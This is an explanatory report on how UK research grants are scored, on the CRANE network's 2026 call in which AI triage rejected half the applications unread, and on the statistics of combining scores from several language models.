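# Scoring and ranking research grant applications with several AI models: the CRANE case in the UK, the evidence and the question of fairness

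## How UK research grants are chosen, and why funders are looking at AI

Public research funders award most project grants by competition. A researcher writes an application, also called a proposal, that describes a project and its cost. Other experts score the applications, and the funder pays for those that rank highest. Some funders now use or test large language models (LLMs) for part of this work. LLMs are AI systems trained on text that can read an application and give it a score with reasons. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that AI removed half of the applications in one British funding call before any person had read them. CRANE, a cyber security research network, ran that call. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, pays for CRANE but is a separate body.

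### Who hands out the money

UKRI allocates more than £8 billion a year, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*. It consists of seven research councils, each responsible for a group of disciplines, plus Innovate UK, which funds innovation in business, and Research England, which supports English universities. Researchers have tested AI scoring on applications to two of the councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC).

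Some research council money reaches researchers through networks that award grants themselves. EPSRC funds networks that bring together people from different disciplines around a shared problem, and a "Network Plus" also gets a flexible fund from which it makes small grants. In one call, UKRI's *EPSRC Network Plus*, the council offered to cover 80% of a network's costs, up to £1.75 million over at most three years. The network writes its own rules for the small grants and picks the winners. Better Water for All Network+'s *Guidance on Flexible Funding Application* (2026), for example, has its own criteria, spread over three stages of review. Under Imperial College London's *EDI Hub+ Flexible Fund* (2025), another EPSRC-backed scheme, the hub's own panel judges the applications, including those for evaluation projects worth £30,000.

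### From application to funding line

UKRI normally uses outside reviewers and then a panel for calls in which researchers choose their own topic, and usually a panel alone for calls on a set topic. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes the marks at each stage of the process with outside reviewers, using 2,267 applications to four EPSRC and ESRC calls from 2023.

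UKRI first sends each application to outside experts. A reviewer typically reads one application, without comparing it with its rivals, and gives it written comments and a reviewer score from 1 (poor) to 6 (exceptional). Most applications in the four calls had between two and six scores. The applicant can respond to the comments. Applications with a low average score go no further, and the rest form the shortlist.

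The shortlist goes to a panel whose members each read several applications. They see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving a panel prescore, a mark from 0 to 10 with one decimal place. Some panels use the prescores to drop more applications without discussing them. At the meeting, the panel agrees a final score for each remaining application and ranks them, without knowing how many of them there will be money to fund.

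UKRI's *How we make decisions* describes two ways of using panel scores to award grants. Where practical, UKRI sorts applications into three tiers. It gives priority to the first, uses any remaining budget to choose among the second (sometimes by partial lottery), and does not consider the third. Otherwise, it funds applications in rank order until the budget runs out, a point called the funding line.

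People already make early cuts in this system. The first cut is fairly rough, because an application can be rejected on the basis of two or three scores from reviewers who haven't seen the competing applications and often disagree with one another. But someone with relevant expertise has read the application by then.

### More applications, fewer awards

Applications to UKRI rose by 35% between 2019–20 and 2025–26, from 17,925 to 24,172, according to UKRI's statistics to March 2026. The award rate, the share of assessed applications that are funded, fell from 27% in 2023–24 to 21% in 2024–25 and 19% in 2025–26.

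Over the last two years, the award rate fell because UKRI made fewer awards, not because it assessed more applications. Between 2023–24 and 2025–26, the number of awards fell by 53%, from 7,606 to 3,567, while the number of applications assessed fell by 32%, from 28,177 to 19,082. If UKRI had made as many awards in 2025–26 as it did two years earlier, the award rate would have been about 40%. UKRI attributes the fall in awards to budget decisions, including a choice to commit less money up front, and to the end of large programmes from the previous spending period.

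Over a longer period, the number of applications did affect the award rate. In an earlier edition of its statistics, UKRI (2025) reported that assessed applications doubled between 2017–18 and 2024–25 while awards grew by only 3%, cutting the award rate from 36% to 19%. UKRI has since changed what it counts, so these figures are not directly comparable with the newer ones. In the earlier edition, Innovate UK accounted for 53% of applications in 2024–25, which suggests that a good deal of the growth came from businesses rather than academics.

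Other funders report a steeper and more recent rise in applications. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI), a group at University College London that studies research funding, gathered figures from 12 funders in six countries. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*. The three-year increase ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

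Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who published these figures in *Nature*, suspect that AI played a large part. Applications began to climb soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a tool that drafts text removes much of the work that once discouraged people from applying. But Rees and Wilsdon concede that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint" the link, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

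The evidence that applicants write with AI is much stronger than the evidence that AI makes them apply more often. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched proposals from two large American universities and published grant abstracts for word patterns typical of AI text, and found that these increased sharply from 2023. At the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, moving from low to high AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher for the same investigator. They found no such link at the National Science Foundation. In Europe, *LLM-assisted proposal writing in competitive R&D funding* (2026), a European Commission working paper, estimates that around 40% of firms' proposal abstracts contained AI-modified text by the end of 2024. Neither study shows how many applications would have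 arrived without AI.

There is also a possible explanation besides AI for the rise in applications to the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships, the steepest in the RoRI figures. Applications went from 10,360 in 2024 to 17,066 in 2025, and about half of the 2025 total came from researchers based outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The EU had been inviting researchers to move to Europe after science cuts and an immigration crackdown in the United States, and Science Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* gives this as the likely cause. In Britain, *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) points to tighter finances, fewer opportunities in some areas and more pressure on researchers to win grants. AI probably explains some of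 the rise, but nobody has measured how much.

The change in scores may trouble funders more than the change in the number of applications. Bulla and Mikula (2026), in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery*, report that only about 5% of Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals now score below the quality threshold of 70%, compared with about 20% in earlier years, so the threshold now rules out few proposals. They attribute the change to AI-assisted writing, though their evidence is that the two developments coincided.

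### UKRI's eight measures

In July 2026 UKRI promised to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031, with a target of 90 days for applicant-led bids, as Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026) reported. In September UKRI followed with eight measures, to start coming together from October:

1. Demand management, which usually means a limit on how many applications each institution may submit to a call.
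2. Larger and longer grants for government and societal priorities, so that researchers need to apply less often.
3. More freedom for UKRI's programme directors to choose an assessment method that suits the call.
4. In-person verification, such as interviews, for higher-risk awards.
5. More distributed peer review, in which the applicants to a call assess one another's applications. A pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53% to 65%, according to Times Higher Education.
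6. A test of "initial triage of applications by UKRI staff, including staff-led desk rejection".
7. A trial of weighted criteria, to balance excellence against the strategic aims of a call.
8. Exploration of AI-assisted assessment, beginning with a retrospective trial on past applications.

Some of these are already in use and others await trials, and UKRI does not expect any one of them to suit every call.

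The sixth measure is easy to confuse with CRANE's "AI triage", which became news in the same month. Triage is a first sorting that removes some applications before full review, and under UKRI's measure the funder's own staff would do it. UKRI's *Desk Rejection Shadow Experiment* (2026) defines desk rejection as early screening in which agency staff remove applications that are unlikely to succeed, without sending them to outside reviewers. For now, staff only score live applications, and UKRI compares their scores with those of the external reviewers to find out whether staff can identify the applications that reviewers would consider unfundable. The staff scores play no part in funding decisions, and UKRI's description of the experiment includes no role for AI.

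The eighth measure covers AI. The UK Metascience Unit, which runs experiments on how research funding works, will compare the decisions people made on past applications with the conclusions AI would have reached. The unit also funds outside research on the subject. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a 12-month project that tests four roles for LLMs, including triage of low-quality proposals. So UKRI is studying AI triage, but people will do the triage it has announced, and its principles include "maintaining the centrality of human judgment".

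### How a language model scores an application

The method is simple enough for any funder with a suitable computer to copy. Thelwall and colleagues publish the instructions, or prompts, they gave their models. The prompt first tells the model that it is an expert academic reviewer, then lists the funder's own criteria, such as whether the work is timely, whether the approach is feasible and whether the team has the right skills. It asks for an overall score from 1 to 6, with fractions if necessary, and explains what each mark means. For example, a 5 is for a very high quality application with very minor weaknesses. The model must write its assessment before giving the score. The prompt ends with the text of the application.

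A single score from an LLM is not very reliable, because the output is partly random and the same application may get a 4 on one run and a 5 on the next. Thelwall and colleagues therefore used two versions of the instructions and five slightly different wordings of the request, and averaged the resulting ten scores. Averaging can also show smaller differences between applications. If a model gives an application a 4 four times and a 5 once, the mean of 4.2 suggests it is slightly better than one that gets a 4 every time.

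They used only open-weight models, which a funder can download and run on its own machines. UKRI made this a condition of access to the applications, which stayed in a secure system cut off from the internet.

The resulting scores are not directly comparable with reviewers' scores. In one of the EPSRC calls, the reviewer scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.82. The ten-run averages from Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized Google model, had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so they were higher on average and covered a much narrower part of the scale. A funder can correct for the higher mean by subtracting a constant, but this doesn't change the order of the applications, and funding depends on that order. Thelwall and colleagues therefore judge the models by rank correlation.

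### Comparing two rankings

Rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that expresses how far two rankings agree. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give -1, and 0 means no relation. Take five invented applications, scored by reviewers and by a model:

| Application | Average reviewer score | Reviewer rank | Average AI score | AI rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
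| A | 5.3 | 1 | 4.7 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4.7 | 2 | 4.9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 4.3 | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4.0 | 4 | 4.8 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 3.3 | 5 | 4.6 | 4 | 1 |

The most common version, Spearman's rho, starts from the sum of the squared differences, here 14. With *n* applications and no ties, the formula is:

rho = 1 − (6 × sum of squared differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

For the five applications this gives 1 − 84/120, or 0.3.

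Another version, Kendall's tau, is easier to picture. Five applications make ten pairs. The model and the reviewers put six of those pairs in the same order and four in the opposite order, so tau is (6 − 4)/10, or 0.2. Adding 1 to tau and halving the result gives the share of pairs on which the two agree, here 0.6. Someone who used the model to pick the better of two applications would agree with the reviewers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

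Neither number shows which applications the disagreement harms. If a funder with money for three grants let the model reject the two applications it ranked lowest, the model would reject E, as the reviewers would want, but also C, which the reviewers ranked third and would have funded.

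## The CRANE call of 2026: half the applications rejected by AI

CRANE (Cyber security Research And Networking Environment) is a Network Plus based in Oxford's computer science department. EPSRC funds it until 2030, according to CRANE's website. ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity* put the grant at £6 million, more than three times the maximum in the Network Plus call described earlier. Andrew Martin, professor of systems security at Oxford, leads CRANE with four co-leads from other universities, and all five are accountable for the network. One of EPSRC's portfolio managers sits on its steering group, according to slides that CRANE (2026) presented to members in June.

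### The call

On 15 June 2026 CRANE opened the main funding call for the first of its three phases. It offered up to about £580,000 for pilot projects on the security of autonomous and AI systems (CRANE, 2026). Each project could run for up to nine months and receive up to £50,000, which would cover 80% of its cost. The budget could fund eleven grants of £50,000, with £30,000 left for smaller ones, or more grants in total if CRANE chose smaller projects.

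Applicants had to be full members of CRANE and work for an organisation that can receive UKRI grants. CRANE relaxed EPSRC's usual rules so that early-career researchers could apply in their own right and ask for their own salary. Each member could lead one application and appear on two at most.

Many applicants probably knew the weaknesses of AI systems well. CRANE's suggested topics included how to avoid automation bias (the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it) and how to keep people in meaningful control of work they share with AI.

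| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 June | CRANE publishes the call |
| 13 July | Deadline for expressions of interest |
| 31 July | Deadline for full applications |
| Early September | Planned meeting of the award panel |
| 11 September | Planned date for telling applicants the outcome |
| 25 September | Times Higher Education reports that AI rejected half of the applications |
| 5 October | Times Higher Education reports that CRANE will assess all the applications again |

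CRANE's timetable allowed only six weeks from the closing date to the outcome, compared with UKRI's own target of 90 days. Most of those six weeks fell in August, when many academics are away.

But CRANE knew the maximum number of applications to expect 18 days before the full versions were due. Everyone who wanted to apply had to submit an expression of interest by 13 July, with the names of the team, a title, keywords and a budget band. CRANE told applicants that this would speed up the review.

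### What CRANE told applicants about the review

CRANE planned to recruit a college of reviewers from its own membership. The reviewers would assess the applications, and an award panel would then rank them by overall quality, identify any that were not fundable and consider the balance of topics. The panel would come from CRANE's leadership team and its Community Advisory Board, which has 13 members, including the five leaders. Reviewers could apply for money, but panel members could not.

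A short clause in the call document said that CRANE "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that members of the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. It added that any use of AI would respect the confidentiality of the applications. In the June slides, CRANE repeated that it might use AI in evaluation, "subject to institutional limitations", but did not explain those limitations. The call's web page, *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, does not mention AI in assessment, so applicants had to open the call document to find the clause.

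The clause may not cover what CRANE did. CRANE can argue that triage is a form of initial assessment, and that the panel was still free to rank every application that passed it. But when AI removes an application, it in effect ranks it below all those that passed, and that ranking is final because the panel cannot move the application up.

The rest of the clause is also hard to reconcile with rejection by AI alone. If nobody reviewed an application, no reviewer could be accountable for the result. CRANE had also given the panel the job of identifying unfundable applications. Applicants who read the whole document would most naturally have expected AI to help the reviewers and a person to look at every application. CRANE did not mention triage or any other kind of rejection before review.

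### What is known about the triage

By 31 July each applicant had to submit a written proposal, a financial summary on CRANE's form, a signed agreement from their institution, and letters from any partners the project depended on. AI then rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them, as Times Higher Education reported.

CRANE gives none of the following details in the call document, the June slides or its web pages about the call:

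- how many applications it received
- which AI models it used, how many, and whether they ran on its own computers
- whether the models scored each application independently, or read one another's assessments and debated them before settling on a score
- whether they saw only the proposal, or also the financial summary and letters
- what instructions they had, and how much weight each criterion carried
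- how CRANE turned the scores into a ranking
- whether it decided in advance to reject half, or set a minimum score that half failed to reach
- whether anyone checked the rejections before they went out
- what feedback the rejected applicants received.

How CRANE chose the cutoff matters a good deal, because if it decided in advance to reject half the applications, it had to do so however good they were. With a minimum score, every application in a strong field could have passed. In the call document, CRANE mentioned only a standard of quality, warning that it might not spend all the money if too few applications were good enough.

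It also matters whether CRANE ranked large and small projects together. Applicants had 1,500 words to request up to £10,000, 2,500 for up to £20,000 and 4,000 for up to £50,000. CRANE asked all of them to cover the same nine points, including the method, novelty, team and main risks. In a single ranking, the smallest projects would have competed against the largest with just over a third as much space. An AI model may need an explicit instruction to allow for this, whereas human reviewers can do so without being told.

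CRANE might have wanted a triage partly because rejecting half the applications in advance halves the reading for reviewers. A hundred applications at the highest word limit come to 400,000 words, not counting the financial summaries and letters, and assigning two reviewers to each would double the work.

### What a model could judge from the text

CRANE listed seven criteria for its reviewers and panel. The first two columns of the table below summarise them, and the other two show what an assessor can find in the application and what they need to know already.

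| Criterion | Question | In the application | Needed from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to the call | Is cyber security central, and does the project match a topic? | Nearly everything | Little, although the topics were only examples |
| Research quality and novelty | Is the question clear, the method suitable and the contribution new? | The question, the method and the applicant's account of earlier work | What other researchers have done, including very recently |
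| Importance of the threat | Does the problem matter to technology, practice, policy or research? | The applicant's argument | How real and how serious the threat is |
| Deliverability | Is the plan realistic for the project's size and length? | The workplan, the timetable and the team's track record | How long such work usually takes |
| Outputs, translation and legacy | Is there a credible route to use or further research? | The promised outputs and any letters from partners | Whether anyone is likely to use the results |
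| Value for money | Are the costs justified and proportionate? | The financial summary | What similar work costs |
| Responsible research | Does the project deal with ethics, security and inclusion? | The applicant's statement | Whether the statement covers the real risks |

A model could judge fit to the call largely from the text. It could also check whether an applicant had addressed ethics and security, but judging whether the answer was adequate would be harder. Novelty and the importance of the threat are also harder to judge, because the application mostly contains the applicant's own claims about them. Models know a lot about cyber security from their training, but the field moves quickly, and a model without web search can't know about work published after its training data ends. Human reviewers don't know everything either, but a specialist is more likely to have heard about recent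 or unpublished work.

Existing tests of AI reviewers cover only some of CRANE's seven criteria. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) used six EPSRC proposals to test how sensitive AI reviewers are to funding, timeline, competency, alignment, clarity and impact. Most of these correspond to CRANE criteria, such as value for money, deliverability and fit to the call. But the experiment did not test novelty, so even a perfect result would not show that AI can apply all seven.

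CRANE also allowed its panel to resolve ties in favour of early-career researchers, but this rule could not help anyone the AI had already rejected. To apply the rule at triage, the system would need data on each applicant's career stage and would have to treat very close scores as ties, because averages with decimal places are rarely identical.

The panel could also recommend revisions or aim for a balance of topics, but only among the applications that reached it. If the AI tended to give low scores to applications on one topic, the panel would have fewer of them to choose from and might not know why.

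### The arguments for and against

Academics responded with dismay and criticised UKRI as well as CRANE. Besides the mismatch with the call document, there are two main arguments against the triage.

One objection concerns the rules that academics themselves have to follow. CRANE promised to follow norms of confidentiality and process "broadly consistent with EPSRC practice". For another call, in which the applicants reviewed one another's work, UKRI (2025) banned reviewers from using generative AI to prepare reviews and from entering applications into it, because the documents were confidential. The comparison isn't exact, since a funder can run a model on its own secure computers, while a reviewer might paste an application into a public chatbot. Still, a researcher who may not use AI to help write a review has some reason to object when a funder lets AI reject an application with no human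 review.

The other argument is that CRANE had very little evidence to rely on. In a paper dated 21 September, ten days after CRANE had planned to announce its results, Thelwall and colleagues wrote that there was no published research on how accurately LLMs score contemporary grant applications. CRANE may have run its own tests, but its call pages do not mention any.

Some points also count in CRANE's favour. It told applicants before they applied that AI might be used. The grants were small, and fully reviewing an application for £10,000 can cost a lot relative to the award. Human reviewers also make rough early cuts in UKRI's normal process. Thelwall and colleagues concluded that AI scores might help identify the weakest applications for early rejection but were too weak to replace experts at the panel stage. This gives some support to AI triage, but less to CRANE's version, because rejecting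 half the applications is likely to remove many that are far from the weakest.

The Innovation Research Caucus's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Evaluation* (2025), a review with recommendations for UKRI, supports AI for administrative steps such as pre-screening and classifying applications, but not for peer review or final funding decisions. Checking that an application is within the word limit and concerns cyber security is clearly pre-screening, but judging the quality and novelty of the research is peer review, and a rejection at that stage is final for the applicant. If CRANE's AI applied all seven criteria, it did what the Caucus advised against. CRANE could defend the triage more easily if the AI had only removed applications that were outside the scope of the call. That seems unlikely, because the applicants were all members of a cyber security network and few of them would have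 proposed research on another subject.

CRANE had other options if it received more applications than it could review. According to Salmon, UKRI now wants every funding call to state at the start whether it will limit applications, and one recent fellowship call warns that limits may follow if too many people apply. CRANE could have set a limit for each university, although this shifts selection to universities, which may have less experience of it. It could have asked applicants to review one another, since they were all members and reviewers were allowed to apply anyway. It could have postponed the results. Or it could have kept the AI triage and had someone skim the rejected applications before the decisions went out. This would have used some of the time saved, but the reader could have caught the worst mistakes.

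UKRI's position is different because it did not run the call. It is also testing AI on past applications first, where a mistake cannot affect who gets a grant, while CRANE used AI on live ones. But CRANE was spending EPSRC's money and had told applicants that it would broadly follow EPSRC's practice, so it was reasonable for critics to ask UKRI what rules it sets for the networks it funds.

### The reassessment

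By 5 October CRANE had agreed to redo the review for all the applications, including those that had passed the triage, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). This is fairer than reviewing only the rejected half, because a panel can rank applications properly only if they have all been through the same process.

The second review also delays the results. Even if it had kept to the original six-week schedule, it would have ended in mid-November, leaving successful applicants about six weeks to start by the end of December, the latest date in the call. A delay is hardest on early-career researchers who asked for their own salary, because some may have needed the grant to stay in work.

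On 3 December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page still listed the call as closed, without giving results or mentioning the reassessment. The only funded projects announced there came from a separate workshop that CRANE had held with another network, SPRITE+. CRANE had not yet reported there how many of the applications rejected by AI went on to win a grant.

Even in a small call, that number could show whether the triage was much better than chance. Suppose CRANE makes 13 awards. If the AI had agreed perfectly with the human reviewers, none of the winners would come from the half it rejected. If it had done no better than a coin toss, we would expect six or seven to come from that half, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 1%.

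Reviewers may mark down applications they know the AI rejected, or be especially generous to make up for it, so CRANE would need to hide the AI's decisions from them. Reviewers also disagree with one another, and a different group would probably choose some different winners, so one or two successful applications from the rejected half would not prove that the AI had done worse than a human reviewer. CRANE promised in the call document to keep a record of its decision-making until after its grant ends in 2030, so it should be able to publish the comparison.

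## How several scores become one ranking, and what a cut does to it

CRANE has not published how it turned AI scores into a ranking. A funder that uses several models has to merge their scores before it can make a cut, and it may reject different applications depending on how it merges the same scores.

### Ways of combining scores

Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, distinguishes pointwise evaluation, in which a model scores one item at a time, from pairwise evaluation, in which it picks the better of two. A funder with pointwise scores has four common options:

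- The plain mean adds up an application's scores and divides by the number of models.
- The standardised mean first puts every model on the same scale. From each score it subtracts that model's average for the whole call, then divides by that model's standard deviation. The mean of the results decides the order.
- The median is the middle score.
- The mean rank replaces each model's scores with places (1 for its highest score, 2 for the next) and averages the places.

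Suppose three models score four applications, and the funder rejects the lower half. All the scores here are invented.

| Application | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Plain mean | Standardised mean | Median | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5.8 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.80 | -0.27 | 4.5 | 3.00 |
| Q | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.13 | -0.11 | 4.4 | 2.33 |
| R | 2.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 3.97 | 0.25 | 4.6 | 2.00 |
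| S | 2.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 3.83 | 0.13 | 4.3 | 2.67 |
| Below the cut | | | | R and S | P and Q | Q and S | P and S |

All four methods reject a different pair, and every application survives under at least one of them.

Model X's scores span 3.6 points, while Y's and Z's each span only half a point. X therefore dominates the plain mean, and R is cut even though Y and Z both put it in their top half. Once the models are on the same scale, P is cut because Y and Z both put it last. Under the mean rank, Q takes S's place above the cut. Z scores S well above the others, which raises its standardised mean, but ranks don't reflect the size of that gap.

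The median is popular because it limits the effect of one outlying model. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of how well LLMs handle legal consultations, uses the median of three AI judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge can't decide the score. The median suits that test because its judges decide whether an answer meets specific requirements, so it amounts to a majority vote. But a grant score is a position on a scale, and models use the scale differently. In the example, Model Z tends to give higher scores than Model Y. P passes with a median of 4.5, which is Z's lowest score, while Q fails with 4.4, which is Y's second highest. Standardising the scores before taking the median would remove this effect, and P and S would then fail.

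Medians also produce many ties when models give whole-number scores. If most applications have a median of 5, a 50% cut falls among them, and the funder needs another way to separate the tied applications.

A more cautious funder could keep the rankings separate and reject only the applications that every model puts in its bottom half. In the example, this would reject no applications. The funder can't fix the number of rejections in advance, so too many applications may remain if it has reviewers for only half of them.

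### Ranking by pairs

In pairwise ranking, the models never give scores. They pick winners, and a statistical method turns the results into an order. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each application *i* a hidden strength θ*i* and assumes that:

chance that *i* beats *j* = exp(θ*i*) / [exp(θ*i*) + exp(θ*j*)]

Two equally strong applications each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 1 in strength raises the stronger one's chance to 73%. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

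*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes this method for conference papers, on the grounds that comparisons are less affected than scores when a model's scale drifts. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a similar tournament among real funding proposals. That tournament also produced written reasons why each proposal was stronger or weaker than others.

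Pairwise ranking improves on the mean rank only if models judge applications better when they see two side by side. If Models X, Y and Z each compared every pair and always preferred the application they had scored higher, R would win six of its nine comparisons, Q five, S four and P three. Bradley–Terry would then give the same order as the mean rank.

It also takes more computing, since 100 applications make 4,950 pairs. *From Replication to Redesign* (2025) reports a high-quality ranking of papers from less than 2% of all possible pairs. That saving doesn't carry over to a small call, because 2% of the pairs gives each paper about 40 comparisons in a pool of 2,000 but gives each application only about two in a pool of 100.

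The order within a pair matters too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on pairs of answers, and all nine favoured the one labelled A despite instructions to avoid this. A funder can show each pair in both orders, at twice the cost.

### Unequal spreads and bunched scores

The wide spread of Model X in the example is realistic. In the first EPSRC call that Thelwall and colleagues studied, the scores from Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a standard deviation of 1.59 with the longer set of instructions, while those from DeepSeek R1 32B had a standard deviation of 0.24. Thelwall and colleagues did not average scores from different models, but a funder easily could.

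A model's influence on a plain mean depends on the variance of its scores, which is the square of their standard deviation. If the scores from Gemma 3 1B and DeepSeek were unrelated, Gemma would supply 1.59² / (1.59² + 0.24²), or 98%, of the variance of their average. The combined ranking would correlate at about 0.99 with Gemma's scores and 0.15 with DeepSeek's. The plain mean would therefore depend almost entirely on Gemma 3 1B, which was much worse overall than the larger Gemma models at matching the reviewers.

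Standardising gives the two models equal influence, but the funder has to do it separately for each set of instructions and each call. The same small model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.49 with the shorter instructions in the same call, and between 0.46 and 0.77 with the longer ones in the other three calls. The standard deviation of 1.59 may come from a few extreme scores. If so, standardising would overcorrect, because dividing by an inflated standard deviation would squeeze the model's ordinary scores together and leave it with little influence over most applications. Ranks avoid this problem because an extreme score can only move an application to the top or bottom of one list.

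Equal influence isn't always desirable either. *Who can we trust?* (2026) points out that averaging across AI judges assumes they are all equally reliable. A funder can give better models more weight, but it needs past applications with human scores to find out which models are better. A new network like CRANE is unlikely to have many.

Score compression, the bunching of scores in a narrow range, makes any cut sensitive to small changes in score. If the ten-run averages from Gemma 3 27B, which have a standard deviation of 0.29, were normally distributed, about 27% of applications would lie within 0.1 of a cut at the halfway point. A single run scoring 5 instead of 4 would raise an application's average by 0.1.

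Human scores are no safer in this respect, despite their standard deviation of 0.82, because each application gets far fewer of them. If one of three reviewers changes a score by one mark, the average moves by 0.33, and at least 30% of applications would lie that close to the middle. The reliability of a ranking depends on the size of the random error compared with the spread, so a funder can't fix compression just by stretching the scale and has to reduce the error, for example with more runs. Human scores can bunch too. Bulla and Mikula argue that so many Marie Skłodowska-Curie proposals crowd above the quality threshold that funding decisions resemble a lottery.

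### Why extra models help less than expected

Averaging works because errors partly cancel out. If one model overrates an application and another underrates it, their mean is closer to the truth than at least one of their scores. But if both overrate it, the mean is too high as well.

To see how much this matters, suppose each model's score is the application's true merit plus an error. Every model's error has the same variance, *s*², and the errors of any two models correlate at *c*. The variance of the sum of *k* errors consists of *k* variances, each equal to *s*², and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, each equal to *cs*². Taking the mean divides the sum by *k* and therefore its variance by *k*²:

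error variance of the mean = *s*² × [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*] / *k*

With three models and unrelated errors, the error variance falls to a third of *s*². With *c* at 0.6, it falls only to 0.73 of *s*². As the number of models grows, it approaches *cs*², so at *c* = 0.6 adding models can never bring it below 0.6 of *s*².

| Number of models | *c* = 0 | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.4 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
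| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

*Error variance of the mean, as a share of one model's error variance.*

The same formula gives an effective number of models, *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*c*]. This is how many models with unrelated errors would reduce the error by the same amount. Three models at *c* = 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.4 such models, and adding more models at the same *c* cannot raise the effective number above 1/*c*, or about 1.7.

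Averaging repeated runs of one model has the same limit. It reduces the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't remove tendencies that recur in every run. In the UKRI data, increasing the number of Gemma 3 27B runs from five to ten raised the model's rank correlation with reviewers only from 0.24 to 0.26.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured *c* on several tasks, but not yet on grant applications. Kohli asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority view of 100 people as correct. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions.

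In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the task closest to triage. They had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared the models' ratings with human ones.

| Source | Task | Models | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Better of two answers | Five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
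| Kohli | Does one sentence follow from another? | Nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Better of two answers | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Kim and colleagues | Rating résumés | 20 models | about 0.65 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Some of these correlations probably overstate how far the models share mistakes. Kim and colleagues define an error as the gap between a model's rating and the human one. If the person who rated the résumé was wrong, every accurate model appears to make the same error. This would be a bigger problem with grant applications, because reviewers disagree so much.

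But Kim and colleagues also found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, which have known answers. In one large set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

Using models from different companies does little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's test, models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies, and the three most similar pairs each paired models from different companies. Kim and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues both found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A plausible reason is that good models already get the easy cases right, so their remaining errors are on the hard cases that they all get wrong.

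Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but doesn't always make the panel more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six of the most capable ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On the same test, three top models from different companies had the highest majority-vote accuracy, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixture. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the mixture did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

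The majority vote of Kohli's nine-model panel was right on 72.0% of the main set of items, whereas models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated weighting of the votes barely helped. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) likewise found that panels of three small models added only 0.06 percentage points to the accuracy of the best one.

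A panel can still be worth using, because a funder has to choose its model before it knows which one is best, and the average member of Kohli's panel scored only about 67.5%. Using several models protects against picking a bad one, even if the panel does little better than a good model would alone.

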